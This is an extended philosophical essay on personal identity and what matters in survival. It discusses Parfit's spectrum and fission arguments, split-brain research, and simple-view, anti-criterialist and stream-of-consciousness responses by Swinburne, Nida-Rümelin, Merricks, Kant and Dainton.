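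It is fairly easy to accept that a question about a club can be empty, but harder to accept this of a question about your own future pain. Suppose you are about to have an operation in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, and the person who wakes up will be in agony. If you ask whether you will feel it, a reductionist can tell you how many of your cells the surgeons will keep and which of your memories and habits will remain, and will then say that you know everything there is to know. Most people would feel that the reductionist hadn't answered their question. Surely you will either feel that pain or not. It doesn't help to say that the sufferer will be partly you. You can be partly in pain if you are drifting in and out of consciousness, but it is hard to see how someone who is fully conscious of the pain could be partly you.

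Parfit does not think all such questions are about words. He imagines an insect, or a creature from another planet, that wriggles after an injury. Even if we knew everything about its behaviour and its nerves, he finds it incredible that whether it was in great pain or merely like a machine could be a question about language. In the surgical case, however, we already know that there will be pain and what it will be like, so the only remaining question is whether to call the person who feels it "me".

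Parfit suspects that many people who feel dissatisfied with this have inconsistent beliefs, because they deny that they have souls but react to the operation as though they did. He may be right, though an opponent could treat the same reaction as evidence that the reductionist has left something out. We cannot tell from the reaction alone which of them is right, so the dispute depends mostly on whether anything could make the answer yes or no.

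### Could there be a hidden line?

Parfit does not hold that only discoverable things can be true, so an opponent can accept that there is a sharp line and that nobody will ever find it. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), a doctoral dissertation directed against Parfit, defends such a line as plausible. It also holds that what matters in survival is continuing to be conscious or recovering consciousness. Consciousness does seem to be either present or absent, but somebody is conscious after every operation in the range, so the return of consciousness cannot by itself mark the line. We would still have to know what makes the later consciousness yours.

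A hidden line could exist even if identity involves nothing beyond facts about bodies and minds. Some philosophers think every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot know, so that a precise number of grains turns a collection of sand into a heap. If they are right, the word "me" has an exact boundary somewhere on the spectrum, and the middle cases do have answers. But this boundary would not matter in the way people wanted. The grain that completes a heap is just like the others, and it would be strange to be terrified of an operation because it went one cell past the limit for using a word. Parfit similarly argues that if we draw the line ourselves, it would be irrational to regard the last case before it as being as good as survival and the next as being as bad as death.

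### Does a blurred edge make identity unimportant?

Parfit goes further and concludes that personal identity is not what matters in survival. This doesn't follow from the existence of borderline cases. No exact moment separates childhood from adulthood, but it matters whether a driver is six or forty. Identity might likewise matter in all the clear cases, which include nearly all actual cases.

Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), gives a better version of the argument. In the middle of the spectrum, whatever relation justifies special concern for your own future seems to hold, to a limited degree, between you and the resulting person. Identity is all or nothing, so it cannot be that relation. Gustafsson also mentions a reply that draws on David Lewis, who thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages. If being a person comes in degrees, then so does being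 stages of the same person, and your concern can fade along the spectrum together with the relation that justifies it. But this reply reintroduces people who are partly you, which seemed unintelligible when we imagined the pain.

Parfit's own theory also has a cut-off, at half the usual number of psychological links. Brueckner (1993), in *Parfit on what matters in survival*, finds it hard to see why half should be special.

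Another of Parfit's arguments does not depend on borderline cases. He claims that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. Suppose you are partly paralysed and your identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can graft your head onto his healthy body. If persons are bodies, the person who wakes up will be your brother, wrongly convinced he is you, and you will be dead. But your death would consist only in your brain receiving blood from a different heart and controlling different limbs. Hardly anyone thinks this matters in itself, any more than having a new kidney does. So Parfit thinks you should accept the operation without worrying about who will wake up.

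Mark Johnston replies that the facts about hearts and limbs may instead matter *because* they add up to your living or dying. He adds that if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, none of which matters in itself, so by Parfit's reasoning nothing would matter at all. Parfit answers that he had a closer relation in mind. Someone who understood our concepts could not work out everything important about you from how every particle in your body moved, but could work out whatever there was to know about your identity from the facts about your body and mind. This seems to answer the objection about particles. It also means that the argument works only if, once we know the other facts, questions about identity really are questions about words.

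### How many things are sitting in your chair?

Olson (2019), in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, argues that Parfit's striking conclusions do not follow from reductionism, but depend on an assumption that Parfit never states, which Olson calls a capacious ontology of material things. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, explains it as the view that every region of space and time that is full of matter contains a material thing that fits it exactly. On this view, many things besides you are now in your chair, including one that consists of all of you except your left hand and one that came into existence last Tuesday.

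Whether you survive a case in the middle of the spectrum looks like a question about language if there are two thinking things in your chair. Suppose that one will cease to exist if surgeons replace more than 40% of its cells, and the other will last until they have replaced 60%. If they replace half, the first is gone and the second still exists, so whether you survived depends on which of them the word "you" referred to. If there is only one thinking thing in the chair, whether it still exists after the operation may have no definite answer, but the question no longer looks like a choice between two descriptions.

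The same assumption makes trouble for Parfit's argument that identity is unimportant. Noonan sets out two claims that Olson distinguishes. Parfit's claim is that your reason for special concern is never that anyone survives, only that some future person is psychologically continuous with you. The weaker claim is that someone always has to survive, but it could be another person who until then had occupied exactly the same space as you. If the world contains as many things as the generous view allows, then even when one person divides into two, someone who was there beforehand survives, so such cases cannot show that survival is unnecessary. Noonan thinks the problem remains even without the generous view, and he concludes that there is at present no good reason to believe that identity does not matter.

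This criticism does more damage to what Parfit infers from reductionism than to reductionism itself. A reductionist can openly accept that more than one of you is in the chair, as some philosophers do, and settle for the weaker claim about survival. A reductionist who thinks there is only one of you in the chair needs some other reason for saying that "Will it be me?" is a question about words.

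## What happens to a person whose mind is divided in two?

Parfit's best-known argument against the importance of identity starts from fission, a case in which one person becomes two, and does not rely on vague boundaries. David Wiggins described the case in 1967, and Parfit built his argument on it in *Personal Identity* (1971).

Suppose you are one of identical triplets. Your body is dying but your brain is healthy, and an accident has destroyed your siblings' brains but left their bodies intact. Surgeons put the left half of your brain into one sibling's head and the right half into the other's. Two people wake up. Philosophers call them Lefty and Righty. Each seems to remember your childhood, has your character, and is sure of being you.

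No surgeon can divide a brain and transplant both halves. Parfit has to suppose that the two halves of your brain have the same abilities and that surgeons can divide the lower brain too, which he expects will always be impossible. He thinks this does not matter, because the one part of the story that might have been deeply impossible, the division of a stream of consciousness, has already happened in split-brain patients. People have also survived with only one working hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, even the left one, which controls speech. So if surgeons had transplanted one half of your brain and destroyed the other, believers in psychological continuity would say you woke up in your sibling's body.

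But whatever made that one survivor you also holds between you and Lefty, and between you and Righty. If it is enough for identity, then you are Lefty and you are Righty. Identity is transitive, so Lefty is Righty. Yet they seem to be two people, since Lefty can have a headache in Oslo while Righty feels fine in Lima. Arnold Zuboff argues, partly from divided brains, that all conscious lives have the same experiencer. Someone who holds that view can say that both are you, but everyone else has to give up at least one of these claims.

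### Neither, one or both

The most common solution is to add a non-branching rule, under which a later person is you only if she alone is psychologically continuous with you. Lefty and Righty are both continuous with you, so neither of them is you, and you ceased to exist during the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule isn't circular, because we can count the people who exist at one time without knowing who any of them used to be. People who think you go wherever enough of your brain goes need the rule as well.

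This rule implies that you die because both transplants succeed. If the surgeon had destroyed the right half of your brain, you would have survived. So if you wanted above all to go on existing, you would have reason to bribe the surgeon to destroy it, even though Lefty's brain, body and memories would be the same either way. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The rule also implies that you would die if surgeons gave one of your hemispheres to someone else and left the other working in your own head.

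Animalists can say that neither person is you without accepting this consequence. On the usual version of their view, you are the organism that the surgeons left behind, so transplanting only one half of your brain would not have saved you either. They still face the difficulty raised by ordinary brain transplants.

You might be just one of the two, but it is hard to say what would make you Lefty rather than Righty when both halves are equally good. A soul could settle it by following one of them. Parfit says in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm insisted that "Will I be Lefty?" has a plain yes-or-no answer even if all our usual criteria break down. But nobody could discover the answer. If you woke up as Lefty, you would know that Righty was equally confident of being you and that at least one of you was wrong.

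Parfit considers two ways you might survive as both without contradiction. Lefty and Righty might be one person with two bodies and a divided mind. He doesn't dismiss this outright, but he imagines them meeting years later, not recognising each other, and playing a game of tennis that we would have to describe as one person playing against himself. Alternatively, they might be two people who together make up a third, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. But if they fought a duel and one died, it would be unclear whether one person or two had been killed, and how many were left.

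David Lewis's answer, known as multiple occupancy, is that there were two of you all along, each a different series of stages. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* compares them to two roads that run together and then fork. Before the operation, the two people, Lefty and Righty, have the same stages, so they sit in the same chair and think the same thoughts. There is no contradiction, because Lefty and Righty are not identical to each other.

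On this account, the number of people now in your chair depends on whether surgeons divide your mind next year. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Lewis makes it easier to accept by letting us count people as one if they have shared all their stages so far. He admits that some predictions will then be ambiguous, such as "I will wake up in the left-hand bed", which is true of one of you and false of the other. The account also requires people to have parts spread out in time, as a football match has two halves, and many philosophers deny that people have such parts.

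A reductionist could also refuse to choose. *Parfit on Division* lists several such answers, including that it is indeterminate whether you are Lefty, Righty, both or neither, and objects that Parfit never argues against them. Parfit thinks the question is empty and says only that "neither" is the best description of what happened. If he is right, it matters little which answer we choose.

### From "neither is me" to "identity is not what matters"

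Suppose, then, that neither Lefty nor Righty will be you. Should you dread the operation as you would dread death?

Lefty has the same half of your brain in the double transplant as the one survivor would have if the surgeons had destroyed the right half, and each has your memories because of it. In the single transplant, your relation to the survivor gives you everything you want from survival. Parfit thinks your relation to Lefty must therefore give you the same, since the relation hasn't changed and the only difference is that Righty exists in another room. You would then have everything that matters in survival even though nobody alive would be you, so identity cannot be what matters. Parfit thinks what matters is the psychological relation he calls Relation R.

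Parfit imagines a drug that would double your remaining years, and says it would be wildly inconsistent to regard taking it as death. Fission also doubles your remaining years, but the two sets of years run at the same time. Reductionism makes the argument stronger. If there is no further fact about who is who, then your not being Lefty just consists in your being related in the same way to someone else too, which does not seem like a reason for terror.

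The argument assumes that what matters in your relation to Lefty cannot depend on what happens to anyone else. That isn't true of every relation people value, since a marriage might well be worse for one spouse if the other had a second spouse. Parfit makes a similar comparison. He allows that fission might not be quite as good as ordinary survival, just as being married twice might not be quite as good as being married once, but he says it would be absurd to claim that being married twice amounts to remaining single.

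### Can identity be saved?

Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, but hoped to show that identity matters too. On his account, two stages have the right psychological links exactly when a single person has both.

Parfit replies that Lewis has secured the survival of the wrong person. Suppose that Lefty dies a week after the operation and Righty lives for forty years. Before the operation, they share a stage that has the right psychological links to all of Righty's later stages. So Lefty has what matters for forty years if psychological links are what matter, but for only a week if identity is what matters.

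In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) concedes that if Lefty had wanted Lefty in particular to survive, he would not have got what he wanted. But he argues that Lefty could not have had that wish. Before the operation, Lefty and Righty share all their thoughts, and a single thought cannot be both a selfish wish for Lefty and a selfish wish for Righty. They can only wish in the plural, either that at least one of them survives or that both do. Lewis thinks the weaker wish counts, because if the stronger one did, Righty would not have what matters either, and he clearly does.

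Lewis illustrates this with an insurance scheme from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. The person who dies does not come back, but someone who shared that person's life up to the last recording goes on living. If the scheme would satisfy your desire to survive, your desire is mainly the weaker one.

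This makes Lewis's view consistent, but the common-sense view was that you want *yourself* to survive. On Lewis's account, Lefty's wish comes true even though he will be dead in a week. Lewis has saved something closer to the weaker claim that Olson distinguishes from Parfit's, on which the survivor need not be you.

Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, but denies that two successors can preserve what does matter. Other philosophers have offered reasons for this view. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that planning presupposes one future self who will carry out the plan, and Susan Wolf asks how we could sensibly divide one person's property and obligations among several successors.

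Savage's own argument starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies you with an endless series of pleasant but illusory experiences. You could enter it gradually enough to remain psychologically continuous with yourself, yet many people would recoil from it. Savage infers that what matters is a continuing life trajectory, which depends on your place in the world as well as on links within your mind, and that fission preserves this less well than ordinary survival does. The practical worries seem to me to show only that fission would be inconvenient, not that it would be like death. The argument from the machine is more promising, but people could dislike the machine because it gives them a bad life, without thinking that it ends their existing one.

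### The original beside the copy

The two successors in fission have equal claims to be the original person, unlike you and your replica in Parfit's branch-line case. There the scanner damages your heart, leaving you on Earth with a few days to live, while your replica on Mars has forty years ahead of him. He promises to love your wife, look after your children and finish your book, but you find this only slightly consoling. Parfit thinks your relation to the replica still contains almost everything that matters in survival.

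One difficulty is that the replica is psychologically continuous with you as you were when you pressed the button, but not with you as you are now. Parfit answers with the example of sleeping pills he had taken. After swallowing one, you stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half hour. If you solve a practical problem in that time, you have to leave yourself a letter, as you would for another person. Yet hardly anyone would regard that half hour as the last of their life.

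Another difficulty is that your life overlaps with the replica's. To address this, Parfit imagines that you could disconnect your hemispheres by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, you divide your mind for ten minutes and work on a different calculation with each hand. In each stream of consciousness, you can see the other hand writing, but you are as unaware of the thoughts behind it as you are of another candidate's thoughts. Then you reunite your mind and remember doing both calculations. If this is possible, being unaware of thoughts that are occurring now does not show that they aren't yours.

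Parfit admits that the branch-line case is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He also accepts that if the replica had been living his own life for forty years by the time you died, your relation to him would be much worse than ordinary survival.

The case is also a problem for the non-branching rule. *Parfit on Division* reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection that the woman who walks out of the cubicle on Earth, with the same brain and body as before, is surely the woman who walked in. But under the rule, building a replica on Mars is enough to end her existence.

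Gustafsson uses the sleeping pill case to argue against Parfit. Suppose that memories are the only psychological links, and that you took the pill nearly an hour ago. If the chain of links has to run forwards in time, no chain connects you now with the person who will wake up tomorrow, because that person won't remember this moment. You should then be as troubled to learn that the pill was harmless as to learn that it was a deadly poison, which is absurd. We could instead let the chain run back to you at dinner and then forwards to tomorrow. But such a chain also runs from Lefty back to you before the division and then forwards to Righty, so Lefty would have the special concern for Righty's future that people have for their own.

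A defender of Parfit can reply that your beliefs and character last through the night even if some memories don't. Gustafsson thinks such links could hold in trivial ways that nobody would care about, unless we require them to run through a continuing brain. If he is right, the replica on Mars does not give you what matters. It still doesn't follow that identity is what matters, because Lefty and Righty each have a continuing half of your brain.

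### Patients with disconnected hemispheres

The real cases come from split-brain operations, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum. Roger Sperry shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his studies of such patients at Caltech (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*). The operation leaves much of the brain connected. The patients whom Bekir and colleagues tested still had smaller bridges between the hemispheres, such as the anterior commissure, and the pathways deeper in the brain.

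Because each hemisphere sees the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, experimenters can show the two hemispheres different things and compare what the hands do. If the word "hat" appears briefly on the left, a patient's left hand may pick out a hat from a group of hidden objects while the patient says he saw nothing. The hemispheres can also compete. One patient, feeling a pipe he could not see in his left hand, began to write P and I with that hand. His strokes then became lighter and quicker, and he completed the word as PENCIL, presumably because the left hemisphere had guessed. Then the hand crossed out the last letters and drew a pipe.

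In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit simplifies such results into an imaginary test. A patient looks at the centre of a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Each half also displays the question of which colour the patient can see. One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue". Parfit concludes that the patient has two streams of consciousness, each containing one colour. Some people have replied that the right hemisphere works without consciousness. He answers that people who have lost the left hemisphere react much as the right hemisphere does in these tests, and nobody thinks those people are automata.

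Parfit uses this case against what he calls the Ego Theory, which holds that you can see a page and hear the wind at the same time because a single subject has both experiences. In the split-brain patient, seeing red goes together with moving one hand, and seeing blue with moving the other. If one subject has all of these experiences, the Ego Theory cannot explain why they fall into two groups. The Ego Theorist could say that there are two subjects, one for each stream. But Parfit thinks that only one person is involved, partly because it would be so odd to say that two extra people lived for ten minutes during the physics exam. The two subjects would then not be persons, and he sees no reason to believe in them. It is simpler to say that one state of awareness includes seeing red and moving one hand, and another includes seeing blue and moving the other. On this Bundle Theory, causal relations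 tie experiences together and no ego is needed.

Parfit calls this a strong argument but not a refutation. It does count against the idea that having the same owner unifies experiences. But a soul or an animal could own both streams while something else, such as the wiring of the brain, separated them. In that case, one experiencer would have experiences that it never has together, and the fact that you don't feel your neighbour's toothache would not by itself prove that someone else feels it.

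All of this assumes that there are two streams of consciousness, and recent experiments conflict on how divided the patients are. Pinto and colleagues reported patients with a complete cut who could respond with either hand to things shown on either side, and argued that "motor unity" survives the operation. Volz and Gazzaniga suggested that such patients might be cross-cuing, where one hemisphere picks up the answer from something the other makes the body do, such as a small movement.

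In December 2025 Bekir and colleagues reported no sign of motor unity in their three patients with a complete cut. One of them, TJ, was blindfolded while a researcher touched her fingers. She pointed to the right spot with the thumb of the same hand 26 times out of 26, but showed the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30. When the researchers put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted she felt nothing. She also failed to copy simple patterns of blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but then copied most of them quickly with her left.

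The results were less uniform than this suggests. Another patient with a complete cut, NR, copied every pattern with both hands and could follow spoken instructions with either. His family said he regularly practised similar tasks. The researchers also ran few trials, and they stopped some tests after one or two attempts because the patients were struggling.

The researchers had expected the patient who kept about a centimetre of his corpus callosum to share only visual information between his hemispheres, but he could also match touches across his hands and name objects he held in his left hand. They first tested him almost six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant had shown partial disconnection when tested within months. His brain may have slowly reorganised itself around the remaining fibres. If so, a mind might divide and then gradually reunite,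 and it could be hard to say when two streams became one.

Even a complete failure to share information might not amount to two streams of experience. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) notes that philosophers dispute whether split-brain findings show a division in phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience) or only in access consciousness (the availability of information for things like speech and action). A patient might have a single field of experience but be able to use only part of it with each hand.

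*Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, split hemispheres have two separate conscious experiences, and the experience patients report is largely unified. Sperry tried to disprove the third claim. The paper instead rejects the first, arguing that the unity of the mind is only apparent and that the corpus callosum is not essential to it.

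Patients' own reports of unity are weak evidence in this dispute, because the left hemisphere controls speech in most patients. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, but the same hand could locate every touch on its own fingers.

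## Could the experiencer be something beyond body, memory and character?

Suppose a surgeon is about to divide your brain and put each half into a new body. Afterwards he will torture one of the two people and make the other rich, and he lets you choose which one gets the money. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes a choice like this in *Personal Identity: The Dualist Theory* (1984). If you are thinking only of yourself, you will want to pick the person who will be you, and the choice will feel like a terrible gamble. Yet you may know exactly where each half of your brain is going and what both people will remember, so Swinburne infers that you must be uncertain about something else. On his view, the question of which person's experiences will be yours has an answer, even if nobody ever finds it out.

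According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swinburne takes a person to be an organism together with an immaterial soul. On this view, if your brain were divided between two people, which of them was you would depend on which half your soul followed.

Philosophers call positions like this the simple view, on which being the same person over time doesn't consist in any bodily or psychological relation. Butler and Reid held it, as did Chisholm in the twentieth century. Its defenders can accept the hidden line in Parfit's Combined Spectrum because they think you either survive an operation or you don't.

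Parfit would expect people to feel that they were gambling, since he thinks most of us react as if we had souls. So the feeling alone is weak evidence for the simple view, and its defenders need an argument that the feeling corresponds to a real fact.

### Giovanni's restaurant and Tim's future

Martine Nida-Rümelin's *Transtemporale Identität bewusstseinsfähiger Wesen* (2008) compares two changes of mind. In the first, Giovanni is a regular at Lucia, a restaurant in Naples whose owner and chef are about to close it and open a restaurant called Lucia in New York. In May, he thinks that a restaurant's name, owner and chef make it the restaurant it is, so he believes that Lucia will reopen in New York. In June, a friend persuades him that only the location and furnishings count, so he now believes that Lucia will cease to exist. He still expects exactly the same events, and if he thought about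 it, he would admit that he had only changed his mind about how to describe them.

Tim lives in a future society where people regularly have a machine copy everything stored in their brain into a new body grown from their own genes. In May he accepts a psychological theory of identity and looks forward to feeling young again after his procedure on 1 September. In June a philosopher convinces him that nobody can outlive their body. He can't get out of the procedure, so he now expects to experience nothing after that date. Like Giovanni, he has learned nothing new about what will happen to the machine or to the person who steps out of it, but unlike Giovanni, he feels he has changed his mind about what is going to happen.

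Nida-Rümelin uses this difference against attempts to translate thoughts about one's own future into other terms. Perhaps "I will feel young again" meant in May that someone with the right psychological link to Tim would feel young again, and in June that someone with the right bodily link to him would. Tim believes the first claim in both months and the second in neither, so if these translations were correct, he would have changed his mind about neither, and it should seem to him that he had merely redescribed the future. It doesn't seem that way to him. Nor would it to his best friend Jim, who goes through the same change of opinion and tries desperately to keep Tim out of the machine. Nida-Rümelin thinks we understand the future of babies and animals in the same way, although they can't think about themselves as "I".

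She allows that all this might be an illusion. But the illusion would be permanent and run through nearly all our thinking about ourselves and other people, and she says we should believe we are under it only if very strong reasons force us to. Her alternative, which she calls subject-body dualism, is that an experiencer has a body but is neither that body nor made of it. She rejects the traditional picture of a soul made of immaterial stuff, but her view still faces the old problem of how something that isn't material can affect matter. Many philosophers would count that as a very strong reason to conclude that we are under an illusion.

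There may be a way to avoid both. Ludwig (2013), in *The Argument for Subject-Body Dualism from Transtemporal Identity*, points out that when you think "I", you refer to yourself directly, without describing what kind of thing you are. This would explain why Tim's thought stays the same while his theory changes. It would also let a materialist say that Tim really did change his mind about a fact, because he changed his mind about what kind of thing he is and so about whether he can survive the machine.

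Ludwig mainly targets a version of the argument that uses fission. Andrea is about to divide into two people, and waking up as the one on the left and waking up as the one on the right seem to be two different futures for her. Her bodily and psychological relations to both people are exactly alike, so if she were a material thing, nothing could make one of these futures the real one. Nida-Rümelin concludes that she isn't a material thing. Ludwig replies that Andrea could also end up as neither person, and that a materialist should say she will. Her being unable to rule out waking up on the left doesn't show that she could, just as a person who knows no chemistry can't show that water could have been an element by being unable to rule out that it is one. Nida-Rümelin replied that he had missed her intended meaning, and Ludwig (2017) answered that our direct way of thinking about ourselves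 is enough to explain why both outcomes seem open.

He concedes that if it is really possible, and not just possible for all we know, for an experiencer to survive fission as one of the two people, then conscious states can't be reduced to physical or functional ones.

### The pebble and the girl

The simple view would also explain what you learn when someone tells you that you will live the life of a girl who has no connection with you. To show how such a claim could be meaningful, Nida-Rümelin, in *La nature individuelle non-descriptive des êtres conscients*, starts with a pebble that she found on a beach and named Nero. If the Earth's history had gone a little differently, the same particles might still have come together in the same way to form a pebble exactly like Nero. We can say that this pebble might not have been Nero, but she thinks we have no idea what the difference would be.

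In one possible history, your parents have a child with your genes, who grows up to have your character, job and friends. Nida-Rümelin thinks we understand very well the difference between that child being you and you never having existed. If the child is you, you see through its eyes and feel pain when its body is injured, whereas if you never existed, you experience nothing. Some philosophers hold that anyone with exactly your origins would have to be you. She doesn't need to deny this, because she claims only that we understand what the difference would amount to.

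If she is right, the claim about the girl tells you that you will be the one who feels the burn. That is a fact about the girl's life that no description of her brain and behaviour would include, so the claim isn't like being told that some trees are a copse.

The comparison with the pebble is the weak point. When you imagine living that other life, everything you picture, such as the view from the window or the pain in the hand, is there whether or not the child is you. Bernard Williams made a similar point about imagining that you are Napoleon. You can picture the battlefield at Austerlitz through his eyes, but you yourself don't appear in the picture. Nida-Rümelin replies that she means thinking of a particular experiencer and asking what difference it would make to *that* one, not imagining what a life is like. The clarification is fair, but a reductionist will say that pointing at an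 experiencer and saying "that one" tells us no more than pointing at Nero does.

The simple view therefore allows one experiencer to have two lives. For Swinburne, you would live the girl's life if your soul became hers. For Nida-Rümelin, you would live it if you were the experiencer who had her body, and this would not consist in anything further. Neither requires the girl to remember you. But the view gives no reason to think that this ever happens, or that you are more likely to be this girl than any other child. Himma (2010), in *Explaining why this body gives rise to me qua subject*, argues that a complete physicalist theory would have to explain why the atoms of his body give rise to him rather than to some other conscious subject, and that we need souls to explain it. A reductionist would deny that there is anything to explain, since on that view there was no particular "him" before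 his body existed.

### Persistence without a criterion

You can think that nothing informative can be said about what persistence consists in without believing in souls. Merricks (1998), in *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time*, argues for this view about people, trees, ships and all other concrete things that last. He recognises his small daughter by her face, voice and habits, but these, like fingerprints, are only evidence that she is the same child. Most philosophers assume that there is also a criterion, which would tell us what her being the same child consists in without already mentioning that she is the same child.

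Merricks thinks that this assumption has no support. Knowing what a mountain is may involve knowing that mountains can't be liquid, but hardly anyone who knows what a mountain is could say exactly what it takes for one to go on existing. A criterion is also a surprisingly strong claim, since it implies that two separate facts, such as your still existing and someone's having your memories, could not possibly hold without each other. We sometimes have a reason to believe such a claim, as when we see that a flat figure with three sides must have three angles. But nobody would believe, without a reason, that the Pacific had to be larger than the Atlantic if and only if Columbus sailed to America. Merricks thinks that criteria of identity are more like the claim about the Pacific.

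He denies that his view would allow him to turn into a hatbox tomorrow, because he holds that he is essentially a person and that no person could be a hatbox. His view also doesn't make it a mystery that he will still be alive next week, since he has enough food and oxygen and doesn't step in front of trains.

The argument depends on who has the burden of proof. Someone who thinks that people are wholly physical has a reason to want a criterion, because if the same particles move in the same ways in two situations, it is hard to see how you could survive in one and not in the other. Merricks admits that his conclusion makes little difference to someone who thinks that a ship is nothing over and above its planks, and the same presumably goes for someone who thinks that people are nothing over and above their parts. Langford's *A Defence of Anti-Criterialism* (2017) answers objections by Matt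 Duncan, Sydney Shoemaker and Dean Zimmerman.

On this view, much less follows from the girl having none of your memories. Merricks considers whether a thing could stop existing and later exist again. Since he thinks there are no criteria of identity, he says we can't rule this out by claiming that it would break one, or show that it is possible by inventing one that it would satisfy. So one experiencer might have two lives with a gap between them, and nothing informative would make both lives belong to it. The lack of any link between you and the girl is still good evidence that she isn't you, because we use such links to tell who is who, but it isn't proof. Merricks adds that we can't simply stipulate in a thought experiment that some criterion holds and conclude that the person has survived, which is a problem for many of the stories on both sides of this debate.

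### Kant's elastic balls

We might not need arguments of this kind if each of us were directly aware of having been the same experiencer all along. Immanuel Kant examined this idea in the Third Paralogism, a passage in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A paralogism is a faulty piece of reasoning, and here the faulty inference is from the soul's consciousness of being the same at different times to the conclusion that it is a lasting person.

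When an elastic ball hits another of the same kind head-on, it stops and passes all its motion to the second. In a footnote, Kant asks us to imagine thinking substances that pass on their mental states in this way. The first gives all its thoughts, together with its consciousness of them, to the second. The second passes these on to a third along with its own, and so on. The last substance would be conscious of everything that had happened to all the others as though it had happened to itself, but it would not have been the same subject throughout.

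If something replaced your soul every night and gave the new one everything in the old one, you would still wake up remembering yesterday, with your usual opinions and an ordinary feeling of having been here all along. By the age of thirty you might have had ten thousand souls. If a soul carries no memories of its own, a single soul could also lose everything in it and start again with a new body without noticing any change.

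The same is true between two lives. If your soul became the girl's but brought no memories, she couldn't tell from her experience. If she seemed to remember your house, as some children seem to remember past lives, that wouldn't show that she had your soul either, because a different soul could have received the memories. Souls could be detectable if memories always moved with them and couldn't move without them, but that isn't part of the simple view.

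In the Gifford Lectures' *Identity and Continuity of Experience*, a critic of Parfit makes an objection to quasi-memory that recalls Butler's. The critic argues that direct knowledge of another person's past would be more like clairvoyance than remembering. This may be right about what memory is, but it doesn't help the last ball in Kant's line tell which of the two it has, because they would feel the same. Nida-Rümelin suggests that whenever we feel, act or remember, we are unreflectively aware of ourselves as lasting experiencers, and that this awareness shows us what we are. Her view has a similar difficulty, because Kant's last ball would have that awareness too.

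Kant's example doesn't rule out lasting souls. A believer can say that we should trust our apparent memories, as we trust our eyes, until we have some reason not to, and that one lasting subject explains them more simply than ten thousand would. But the believer must accept the very strange conclusion that if your soul had been replaced last night, you would have died, and neither you nor anyone who loves you would ever notice.

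The Gifford lecture also argues that a mind can't strictly divide, because you can't have an experience without being at least dimly aware of it. If you had a second body on the other side of the world, you would have to be at least faintly aware of what was happening to it. That would rule out your living a stranger's life at the same time as your own, but not your living the girl's life later, since you are not yet having her experiences. The split-brain patient who said she felt nothing in her left hand, while that hand could locate every touch, is at least an awkward case for this argument.

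### Experience that flows into experience

Kant's substances pass on their states, but he doesn't say whether the experience itself flows from one to the next. The British philosopher Barry Dainton argues in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000) and *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) that this flow is what matters.

When you hear someone sing do, re, mi, you hear do giving way to re, rather than just hearing re and remembering that do came before it. Dainton calls these two experiences co-conscious, meaning that you experience them together, though one comes slightly after the other. Re is co-conscious with mi in the same way. By the time mi sounds, do may have dropped out of your direct experience, but re links the two because the same experience of re belongs both to the stretch that began with do and to the stretch that ends with mi. A stream of consciousness is a chain of overlapping stretches like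 these, and it can go on all day.

Suppose you are lying in bed listening to the rain while a machine gradually replaces your memories, opinions and tastes with someone else's. The sound never stops. It is hard to believe that at some point you ceased to exist and somebody else began hearing it. Dainton uses cases like this to argue that an unbroken stream of experience is enough to keep an experiencer in existence, whatever happens to memory and character. He could also give a different answer about Kant's line of substances. If each substance's experience flowed into the next one's, there would be a single experiencer throughout, however many substances were involved.

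Streams of consciousness stop in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthetic, which is a problem if an experiencer is just a stream, because then nobody survives either one. Dainton can't use memory to connect one day's stream to the next without giving up the idea that flow is more basic than memory.

Dainton's solution is that an experiencer consists of *capacities* for experience, which can exist while unused. A glass is fragile even when nobody is dropping it, and a sleeper can still hear and feel, in the sense that a noise or a pinch would produce an experience. Your capacities for sight and hearing belong to one experiencer because, if both were active, you would see and hear things together. Capacities at one moment belong to the same experiencer as those at the next if the experiences they would have produced would have flowed into each other. A chain of capacities linked this way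 can run through a whole night in which no experience occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Dainton among those who think we persist by psychological continuity, but on his account you could in principle survive with nothing left of your psychology except the ability to be conscious.

This deals well with ordinary sleep, but deeper unconsciousness is harder. If doctors could freeze a brain solid and later thaw it without damage, nothing they did to it while it was frozen would produce an experience. It seems to have lost the capacity for experience and kept only the capacity to regain it. If that is enough for the same experiencer to survive, we need some limit, since in a very loose sense the atoms of a cabbage could also come to support experience. If it isn't enough, the patient who wakes up is someone new. It is also unclear why the experiences *would* have flowed together. If the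 explanation is that one working brain would have produced them, then the brain, rather than the stream, may be what makes the experiencer the same.

On Dainton's view, one experiencer could have what most people would count as two lives, if a capacity for consciousness passed from one to the other without a break. A living brain moved to a new body after losing all its memories would meet this condition. So would a soul that stayed capable of experience between bodies, if souls exist. The girl in our example doesn't meet it, because her capacities developed with a new brain ten years after yours had ended.

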